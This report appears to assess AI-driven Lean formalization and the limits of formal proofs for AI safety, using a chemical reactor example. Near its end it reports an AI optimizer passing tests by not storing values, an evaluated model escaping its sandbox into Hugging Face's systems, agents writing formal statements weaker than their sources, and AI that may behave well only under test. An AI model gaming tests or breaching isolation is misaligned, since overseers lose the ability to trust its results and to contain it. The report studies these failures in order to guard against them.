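Writing the missing Lean code is probably no longer the largest part of the work. In 2026, AI agents formalized two famously difficult proofs in less than a month each. People still have to choose definitions, check that statements mean what they should, and keep the code working as Lean and Mathlib change. There is much less evidence on how long these tasks take.

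### Pages, person-years and lines per day

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it formalizes. Around 2000 Freek Wiedijk measured the factor for several formalizations and got about 4. He compressed the files first, so that long names and indentation wouldn't count.

The ratio of formal to informal length depends on what one counts as the informal text. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 129 pages and the 2026 Lean version takes 13 million lines, or about 100,000 lines per page. But Wiles could cite a large literature, while the Lean proof had to include whatever Mathlib lacked. A reference work that builds up its own background gives a fairer figure. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents translated the Stacks Project, an open textbook on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Its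 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or 2,100 per page. If a printed page has 40 lines, the Lean version is about 50 times as long as the original, without compression.

People usually measured the work on large projects in years. Thomas Hales expected the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture to take about 20 years of work. Knies reports in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* that Georges Gonthier's team spent more than six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem. The original proof has 255 pages and the Rocq version has about 150,000 lines, or roughly 600 lines per page.

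Lines per day is the crudest measure. Mathlib has grown by an average of about 600 lines a day since 2017, counting all its contributors. That rate accounts for the time they spend reviewing and rewriting each other's work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13 million lines between 7 and 17 August 2026, at about 2,000 times Mathlib's average daily rate. They produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 for each line kept. People set priorities with instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

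The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. The later run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. The platform also stored statements and proofs in separate files, which made compilation faster. It described each statement in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it.

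A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, shows how badly the agents predicted their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, would take one to three weeks. That afternoon they cut the estimate to between a few days and a week, but they finished at 9:40 that evening.

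The proof is less useful as a library than its size suggests. It contains the deep theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. It has 29,511 main theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to single files. Anthropic says the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, nevertheless told Anthropic that the work was robust enough for others to build on. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, reports that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalization can now do.

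A smaller experiment, on a budget closer to what a safety team could afford, used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes) in three days.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the classification lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. The Feit–Thompson theorem was its first major step. One contributor to the Lean community's discussions (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) thought it hopeless to ask people to formalize the whole proof but suspected that AI might do it soon, because the arguments are long and need little background theory.

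Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced on 26 October that the company had formalized the theorem in 24 days, with staff directing dozens of agents. The formalization has about 43.1 million lines, or 2,900 per page of the original. Fountoulakis and colleagues add that the project built on existing formalizations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that the agents also found a gap almost 40 years old in the published arguments. No outside group appears to have reported a check of the proof yet, so the claim rests on Axiom's account.

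Both projects had advantages that a reactor proof wouldn't have. Their source texts were complete, and experts had studied them for decades. Their final statements are also easier to check, since a group theorist can recognize a correct definition of "simple group" more readily than an engineer can recognize a correct model of a tank.

### What a numerical textbook costs

VSCL, the Lean library of numerical analysis, is closer to the reactor's mathematics. Fountoulakis and colleagues report that formalizing material from a single book takes months of sustained model use. They paid 1,200 US dollars a month for six subscriptions. When they paid per use instead, one 13-hour run cost about 1,300 dollars, which would come to about 70,000 dollars a month. They warn that subscription prices may not last.

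Cheaper models may help. In one test, two models worked on the opening section and first chapter of a probability textbook. An open-weight DeepSeek model took nearly four hours and cost $4.24, while GPT-6.1 Sol took about an hour and a half and cost an estimated $26.68. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek left one claim unproved and the operators helped in different ways. The figures exclude the time people spent on preparation and final checks.

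They also tested whether an existing library makes new proofs cheaper. They took 60 statements from 54 research papers on topics that VSCL covers and had the same agent prove each one three times with access to VSCL and three times without. All 360 attempts succeeded. The table gives the change in average cost when the agent had access.

| Relevant results in VSCL | Statements | Time | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
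|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| one | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

When the library had nothing relevant, searching it added a little work. One relevant result cut the time by more than half, and further results saved only slightly more time but much more text. The groups are approximate because a language model decided which results were relevant. Half of the 60 statements had no relevant result, even though all of them came from the library's own subject. A team working on the reactor should therefore expect to prove a lot from scratch even after a library for its field exists.

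### Statements that differ from their source

Formalizing quickly is of little use if the formal statements differ in meaning from the originals. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited three AI-written formalizations of textbooks, including OpenMath, their own project on numerical methods for differential equations. They used a language model to check whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's and whether the textbook's implied the Lean one. They counted a Lean statement as different if the model judged that it did not imply the textbook's.

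| Project | Subject | Statements that differ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | numerical methods for differential equations | 42% |
| M2F | mostly analysis | 25% |
| RepoProver | algebraic combinatorics | 18% |

OpenMath had no `sorry` in its finished proofs and no extra axioms, so it would have passed the usual checks. But its Lean statements differed from the textbook in a few recurring ways. Some covered only part of a textbook statement, such as one of three quantities that a definition introduces together. Others added a hypothesis, which makes a theorem weaker. In one case the textbook had a result for matrices of any size $n$, and the agents proved it only for $n=1$ to $n=7$, as seven separate theorems.

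Two of the researchers checked 20 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 18. Both mistakes made the formalization look worse than it was. One concerned power-bounded matrices, whose powers never exceed a fixed size. Engineers use this property to show that errors don't grow as a simulation steps forward in time. The textbook defines it by the existence of a bound, and the Lean definition takes the bound as an argument:

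```lean
def PowerBounded {A : Type*} [SeminormedRing A] (M : ℝ) (a : A) : Prop :=
  ∀ k : ℕ, ‖a ^ k‖ ≤ M
```

The model wrongly treated `M` as an extra assumption. `∃ M, PowerBounded M a` is exactly the textbook's property, and Mathlib often states things this way. The researchers agreed with 8 of the 10 "different" verdicts in the sample. If that proportion held throughout, OpenMath's true rate would be about a third, though ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

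Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath did worst because Mathlib covers so little of its subject. If so, the reactor would also be hard to formalize, since it needs many subjects that Mathlib barely covers. But the comparison can't establish the cause, because the three projects also used different agents and different kinds of source text, and most of M2F's "source" statements were descriptions that its own agents had written.

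For a single safety theorem, only the final statement and the definitions it relies on have to be faithful. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that put everything a reader must inspect in one 170-line file, less than 1% of the whole project. About a quarter of those lines are definitions being added to Mathlib, where reviewers will check them again. In a library that other people cite, every public theorem needs the same care.

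Auditors have started to standardize this work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) sorts discrepancies into categories such as missing statements, unfaithful statements, and extra hypotheses that turn out to be mathematically necessary. Its auditing agents also search the code for words like "bridge", "residual" and "assumptions", which often mark an unproved step that someone has turned into a hypothesis. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that uses fixed rules to find likely matches for a paper's theorem, then has a language model judge only those matches. A separate step checks what each proof depends on.

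Checking one formal statement can take experts weeks. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists took until 10 November to confirm that the Lean statement matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

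### A bug that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof exploits a bug in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that extracts part of a string. If a program asks for one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean's ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, and `native_decide`, which runs compiled code, proved that it wasn't. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction.

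The kernel worked correctly. The fault was in the compiled code, a risk the Lean manual warns about. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory error within about three hours and fixed the remaining disagreement within five days. Anyone who ran `#print axioms` on the fake proof would have seen an extra axiom from `native_decide`. For the reactor, this check matters most for long interval calculations, where people are most likely to use compiled code.

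Kernels can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, an aggregator's article, mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Independent checkers guard against such bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Anthropic checked its Fermat proof with Comparator and with nanoda, a separately written checker. Comparator also confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib. Mathlib has no statement about the reactor, so somebody would have to write and inspect the reference version.

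### Competing definitions and maintenance

Fast agents can worsen the problem of competing definitions. Lean already has two incompatible definitions of Sobolev spaces, and agents could easily produce a third. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that in the Stacks Project the definitions must not "fight with each other". In VSCL's workflow, when a shared definition changes, agents must review every statement whose meaning depends on it, even if all the proofs still compile.

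Merging a definition into Mathlib gives it a permanent place, but reviewers have to read it first. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) compares evaluating such a contribution to code review, where a correct proof is only the minimum. At its average growth rate so far, Mathlib would take about 60 years to absorb the Fermat code. Rewriting would shorten the code a great deal, and Mathlib now grows faster than its average, but the code would still be large relative to that growth. If code stays in downstream libraries instead, each library's maintainers have to repair their proofs when Mathlib renames or restructures something. Agents can probably do much of this repair, though none of the 2026 projects is old enough to show how well.

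### An estimate for the reactor

The following estimate is original to this report. It covers the textbook mathematics that the reactor proof needs and that Lean lacks or has only in part. The low case assumes a perfectly stirred tank, and the high case includes heat flow through the mixture and the wall. The page counts are guesses.

| Part | Low (textbook pages) | High (textbook pages) |
|---|---|---|
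| Random processes over a full day, in several variables | 60 | 200 |
| Control loop, barriers, enclosures of trajectories | 40 | 150 |
| Heat equation with boundaries | 0 | 300 |
| Rounding and numerical methods | 40 | 150 |
| Output limits for the network | 30 | 100 |
| Physical laws and units | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 |

1. **Code.** At 600 lines per page, as for Feit–Thompson, the low case needs 120,000 lines. At 2,900, as for the classification, the high case needs 2.9 million, about one and a half times the size of Mathlib.
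2. **Model time.** Fountoulakis and colleagues say only that a book takes months. Assuming 400 pages per book and two to four months for each, the work takes one to ten months.
3. **Model cost.** At 1,200 dollars a month for the low case and 70,000 for the high case, the total is between 1,200 and 700,000 dollars. Most of this spread comes from the price of the model and not from the mathematics.
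4. **Reading definitions.** *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) describes an AI-written library with about 240 definitions in 80,700 lines, or three per thousand lines. At that rate there would be 360 to 8,700 definitions. If a person needs half an hour for each in the low case and an hour in the high case, that is 180 to 8,700 hours.
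5. **Reading the final statement.** Five people for two weeks, as for Yang–Mills, adds 400 hours.

The reading would take 580 to 9,100 hours, or four months to a little over five years for one person working 1,700 hours a year. At 100 dollars an hour, it would cost 58,000 to 910,000 dollars, more than the model costs in both cases. A team that wanted only this theorem, and no library for others, could read far fewer definitions.

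The assumption about reading time most needs testing, because it has the least evidence behind it and reading accounts for most of the estimated work. The estimate leaves out finding a barrier function for the actual tank, measuring the constants in its equations, and merging anything into Mathlib. At Mathlib's average rate of growth, even the low case would equal about 200 days of contributions from the whole community.

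## Can libraries built for pure mathematics support safety proofs based on world models?

Libraries built for pure mathematics can support the mathematical part of a safety proof. They can supply theorems about a model of a reactor, for example, but not evidence that the model describes the reactor. The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI is mostly about that evidence and about which dangers anyone can model at all, so even a perfect Mathlib would settle little of it.

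### Why some researchers want proofs instead of tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Test results also hold only for conditions like those of the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate in that traffic, but the rate can rise if other drivers become more aggressive. An AI system that recognizes a test might also behave well only during tests. Engineers can use a mathematical model to reason about untested conditions.

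Their historical example is bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The improvement is good evidence for mathematical models but weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers achieved most of it with ordinary calculations and safety margins.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, also argue that an untrusted AI system can deliver a design with a proof that it meets its specification. A small checker then verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system or the people who built it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automatic procedure turned what it had learned into Python code, and a proof in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, showed that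 the code adds any numbers correctly. He thinks it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell drugs without them.

Omohundro has applied the idea to bridges. If someone writes the engineers' design rules in Lean, then "this design follows the rules" becomes a theorem whose proof anyone can check. This approach depends heavily on libraries, because the rules and the mathematics behind them must first exist in Lean.

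### ARIA's programme at the end of 2026

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Dalrymple started it and is now its technical adviser; Nora Ammann directs it. The original plan was to train specialized AI systems that would write models and proofs, to demonstrate the results on physical systems, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

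Most of that plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The tools are fully funded, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

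The programme's applied work now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, the category that includes the reactor, although earlier projects of that kind continue. It called for security work in 2026 and set 30 November as the date for telling applicants in the latest round whether they had won funding. Ammann still lists industrial process control as a possible application, but the programme will probably deliver tools well before it delivers anything like a safety proof for a reactor.

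The thesis doesn't mention Lean or Mathlib. Ammann plans a new modelling language based on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how objects connect and combine. Engineers describe systems with differential equations, Markov processes, circuit diagrams and many other notations, and the new language should be able to express and join all of them. It should handle known probabilities as well as uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. Specifications would use probabilistic temporal logic, which expresses how likely a condition is to hold over a period. In standard notation, the reactor's specification is

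$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.999999}\big[\,\mathbf{G}_{\le 24\,\mathrm{h}}\ T\le T_{\max}\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf G_{\le 24\,\mathrm h}$ means "at every moment of the next 24 hours". Specifications could also limit how much an AI system adds to the risk of harm compared with doing nothing.

Such a language would still need a mathematics library. For example, Ammann wants to allow any state space that is σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact sets cover it. The states of a perfectly stirred tank are pairs of numbers, so its state space qualifies. In an unevenly heated tank the state is a function, and the space $L^2$ of all square-integrable functions is not σ-compact under its usual distance. The functions in $L^2$ whose weak gradients are also square-integrable do form a σ-compact set if the tank has a reasonably regular shape, but that is a theorem about Sobolev spaces that someone has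 to prove. The certificates in the thesis, including barrier functions and trained neural networks that play a similar role, also need theorems showing that a valid certificate implies safety.

### The case against

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts proofs about software but is sceptical of proofs about the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to rule out bugs in the onboard software of a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the post attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

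The post identifies three obstacles.

- **Rough models.** Developers of self-driving cars have strong reasons to want guarantees, yet their models of the road are approximations, and no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.
- **Incomplete initial data.** A simulation needs to know its starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.
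- **Short periods.** A leading simulation in 2022 followed one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting what a new virus does to it could mean simulating years.

The post concludes that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker likewise says that proving DNA sequences harmless would require biology far beyond current science. He or she welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

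The post overstates its opponents' goal when it describes them as hoping for failure rates of 0%. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of failure. But a probability bound depends on the model just as much as an absolute guarantee does, so the main objection still applies.

### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark want much narrower proofs. For example, one can prove that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved authority, rather than prove that a sequence is harmless. People still judge the sequences, and the proof covers only cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. He also wants engineers to design systems so that they can be verified, which is easier than verifying existing ones.

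He answered the claim that guarantees cover only short periods by saying that bridges built to engineering rules can stand for centuries, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. For example, a weight on a spring obeys $m\ddot x=-kx$, so its energy $\tfrac12m\dot x^2+\tfrac12kx^2$ never changes. If the energy is 2 and $k=4$, the weight never moves more than 1 unit from its resting position.

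He is right about this, and the reactor's barrier works the same way. It limits the temperature for as long as the equations hold, whereas the general bound on diverging trajectories becomes useless within a day. But such a guarantee can fail if the equations leave something out. For example, a small periodic push at the spring's natural frequency would make its energy grow without limit.

Omohundro also argued that the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary. Weak models are often enough against an ordinary person, but a powerful AI system may search for the places where a model is wrong. In the reactor example, if fair coin flips set the direction of each 0.001-degree step, the temperature almost certainly drifts no more than about 1.6 degrees over a day. An attacker who chose the direction of every step could make it drift 86.4 degrees. The 1.6-degree theorem is still correct,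 but it doesn't apply to the attacker because it assumes fair coin flips.

The same concern counts against his bridge example. Engineering rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails, and a Lean certificate would confirm that the design followed the rules.

### Is the mathematics available?

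Libraries built for pure mathematics contain only some of the mathematics these safety proofs need. Mathlib alone is enough to state the reactor's risk when time advances in discrete steps. Modeling continuous noise, heat flow in a bounded region or rounding errors requires libraries built on Mathlib, other proof assistants or new work.

A better library could fix this completely, given months of AI work and probably more human time spent reading definitions. The reactor's owner would benefit because some assumptions, such as "the equations have a solution for the whole day", would become theorems. But none of the post's three obstacles is a missing theorem, so filling every gap in Mathlib would not remove any of them.

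### Does the library's form suit modelling?

Mathlib contributors state theorems as generally as they can, which often helps. Marion's construction of a process from its transition kernels works for any state space, so it covers both the stirred tank and the unevenly heated one. Engineers also need theorems that cover a range of uncertain values, such as any coolant temperature between 295 and 305 kelvin, but Lean still has little theory for finding the worst case in such a range.

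*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) contrasts scientific computing with areas of mathematics that have self-contained statements and good library support. In scientific computing, whoever formalizes a problem may also have to construct an algorithm, choose a representation, and state assumptions about boundaries, stability and approximation error. A library could help by offering standard models with those assumptions already stated.

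Reuse by composition means proving facts about parts and combining them into a fact about the whole. Suppose one theorem guarantees that the cooling tower delivers water below 305 kelvin if the returning water isn't too hot. Another guarantees that if the tank receives water below 305 kelvin, it stays below its limit and so returns water that isn't too hot. Each theorem assumes what the other proves, so combining them directly would be circular. The circularity disappears if each guarantee covers the next second whenever the other has held up to now. Induction then extends both guarantees to the whole day, provided both hold at the start. A library could prove this pattern once for all pairs of components. Ammann's programme aims to deliver a collection of such results, while Lean's control libraries so far have the small-gain theorem and little else of this kind.

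An owner who can run a model of the plant can compare its output with the plant's records, which gives evidence about whether the model is right. But a model built on Mathlib's real numbers usually can't be run. A better library would give each model an executable version and a refinement proof connecting the two, which would also save engineers time.

### Does the model match the world?

No proof can establish that a world model matches the physical system it describes. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) quotes Avra Cohn's warning that the word "verified" must not create a false sense of security. In her account, verifying a chip relates a mathematical abstraction of the chip to a mathematical abstraction of its designers' intentions.

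Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, divide the problem into a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, and a model gap, between the real environment and the model of it. In one case, an AI optimizer had to speed up a program that stores and retrieves values. It made the program six times faster by not storing the values. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request and passed every correctness test. Real users' values aren't predictable, but nobody had written down that the program must store whatever users give it.

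Adding detail to a model doesn't prove it complete, because the larger model may also leave something out. Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for bounded problems. For example, a model of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can include all 65,536 possible input pairs. If the only requirement is the correct sum under idealized logic, both gaps close. Accounting for timing, heat and faults would require a larger model with gaps of its own.

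### A valid proof and warm coolant

Take the perfectly stirred tank with a limit of 350 kelvin. Suppose that at the limit, the reaction heats the tank by at most 2.5 degrees a minute, and the cooler incoming material takes away 0.5. With the valve fully open, the coolant removes one twentieth of the temperature difference between tank and coolant every minute. The proof assumes that the coolant is never warmer than 305 kelvin. In Lean the central step is:

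```lean
-- heat: warming before the coolant acts, in degrees per minute
-- Tc:   temperature of the coolant, in kelvin
theorem falls_at_limit (heat Tc : ℝ)
    (h₁ : heat ≤ 2) (h₂ : Tc ≤ 305) :
    heat - (350 - Tc) / 20 < 0 := by
  linarith
```

The coolant removes at least 2.25 degrees a minute and the tank gains at most 2, so the temperature falls whenever it reaches the limit.

One hot afternoon the coolant arrives at 315 kelvin. It cools the tank by only 1.75 degrees a minute, so the tank can warm by 0.25 degrees a minute even with the valve fully open. With $M=8750$, the reaction runs twice as fast at 360 kelvin as at 350 for the same concentration, so the warming can speed up. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this tank because `h₂` is false.

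The probability of a false assumption limits the whole guarantee:

$$\Pr[\text{too hot}]\ \le\ \Pr[\text{too hot and the assumptions hold}]+\Pr[\text{an assumption fails}].$$

If the coolant is too warm on one day in ten years, the last term is about 0.00027 per day. That is about 270 times the reactor's target of one in a million, however small the other term is. Dalrymple and colleagues note that redundancy can help. Two independent cooling circuits with this failure rate would fail on the same day with probability about 7.5 in 100 million. But if both take their water from the same river, a hot day affects both and the calculation is wrong.

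### What runtime monitoring adds

A thermometer in the coolant pipe can check the hypothesis `h₂` while the plant runs. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring every important assumption that someone can observe, because an assumption can fail before anything visibly goes wrong. The hypotheses in a Lean theorem are a useful starting list of what to monitor, and a library could mark which of them are claims about the physical world.

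A monitor needs a safe response to trigger, and that response needs its own proof. Suppose the alarm goes off at 303 kelvin and the plant stops the incoming material. This eventually starves the reaction, but it also removes the 0.5 degrees a minute of cooling that the material provided. At the limit, the coolant removes 2.35 degrees a minute and the reaction can add 2.5, so the tank could at first warm by 0.15 degrees a minute.

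The thermometer also misses other problems. If limescale on the pipes cuts heat transfer by a fifth, coolant at 305 kelvin removes only 1.8 degrees a minute, and the tank can warm by 0.2 degrees a minute while every coolant reading is normal. A second monitor could compare the tank's temperature with the model's prediction, the kind of check that VeriPhy derives from its models and Ammann includes in her plans. At the limit with the valve fully open, the model predicts a fall of at least 0.25 degrees a minute. If each reading can be wrong by half a degree, the measured change can be wrong by one degree. The gap between the measured and predicted change takes about 2.2 minutes to exceed that error, and the tank warms by about 0.44 degrees in that time. The proof has to include a margin for that delay and the emergency response time.

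A monitor can't detect what its sensors don't measure. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors derived from a model can share its omissions, so they advise operators to review those monitors and add independent measurements.

### When the gaps are small enough

Krentsel and colleagues say the gaps are easier to narrow when an authoritative document specifies what people want, a stable formal interface limits which parts of the world matter, an existing implementation shows the intended behaviour, or there is enough data to learn a faithful model. They discuss mathematics, chips, code optimization and learned world models. The table applies these four conditions to four other cases.

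| | Numerical routine, such as a matrix solver | Vehicle's brakes | Reactor | General AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written intent | an equation and an error bound | stop before the obstacle | stay below a temperature | no complete statement |
| Stable interface | number formats and operations | pedal and wheels, but roads vary | sensor and valve, but equipment ages | text and tools that can affect almost anything |
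| Existing reference | slower, trusted routines | existing braking systems | the original controller | human assistants, who disagree |
| Data for a model | hardly needed | plentiful tests on many surfaces | plentiful in normal operation, scarce near runaway | reactions of people, which change |

The numerical routine is most like the 8-bit adder, and a library can supply most of what a proof about it needs. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that formal proofs can show that code matches its algorithm and that a numerical method converges or is stable. The remaining gap is mostly in hardware, such as matrix units that round in undisclosed ways.

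The important unknown for the brakes is how well the tyres grip. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 40 metres if it decelerates at 5 m/s², and in 100 metres at 2 m/s², a plausible value for a slippery road. Engineers can measure grip on many surfaces and use a cautious value, and braking takes only 4 to 10 seconds. A guarantee about a rough model over a short period, which the post concedes is possible, would be useful here.

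The reactor is harder because its pipes, pumps and raw materials change over months, and letting tanks overheat to collect data would be dangerous. A proof is worth having there if its assumptions are few enough to monitor.

The general assistant fails all four conditions. It is more realistic to prove properties of the software that confines it, for example that a program allows only approved network connections. Even such a proof depends on a model of the environment. Krentsel and colleagues describe the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's production systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluators had assumed that the test environment was isolated, but the model reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a proxy for downloading software packages. Krentsel and colleagues advise evaluators to treat isolation as an assumption and to block and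 check outgoing connections before an evaluation starts.
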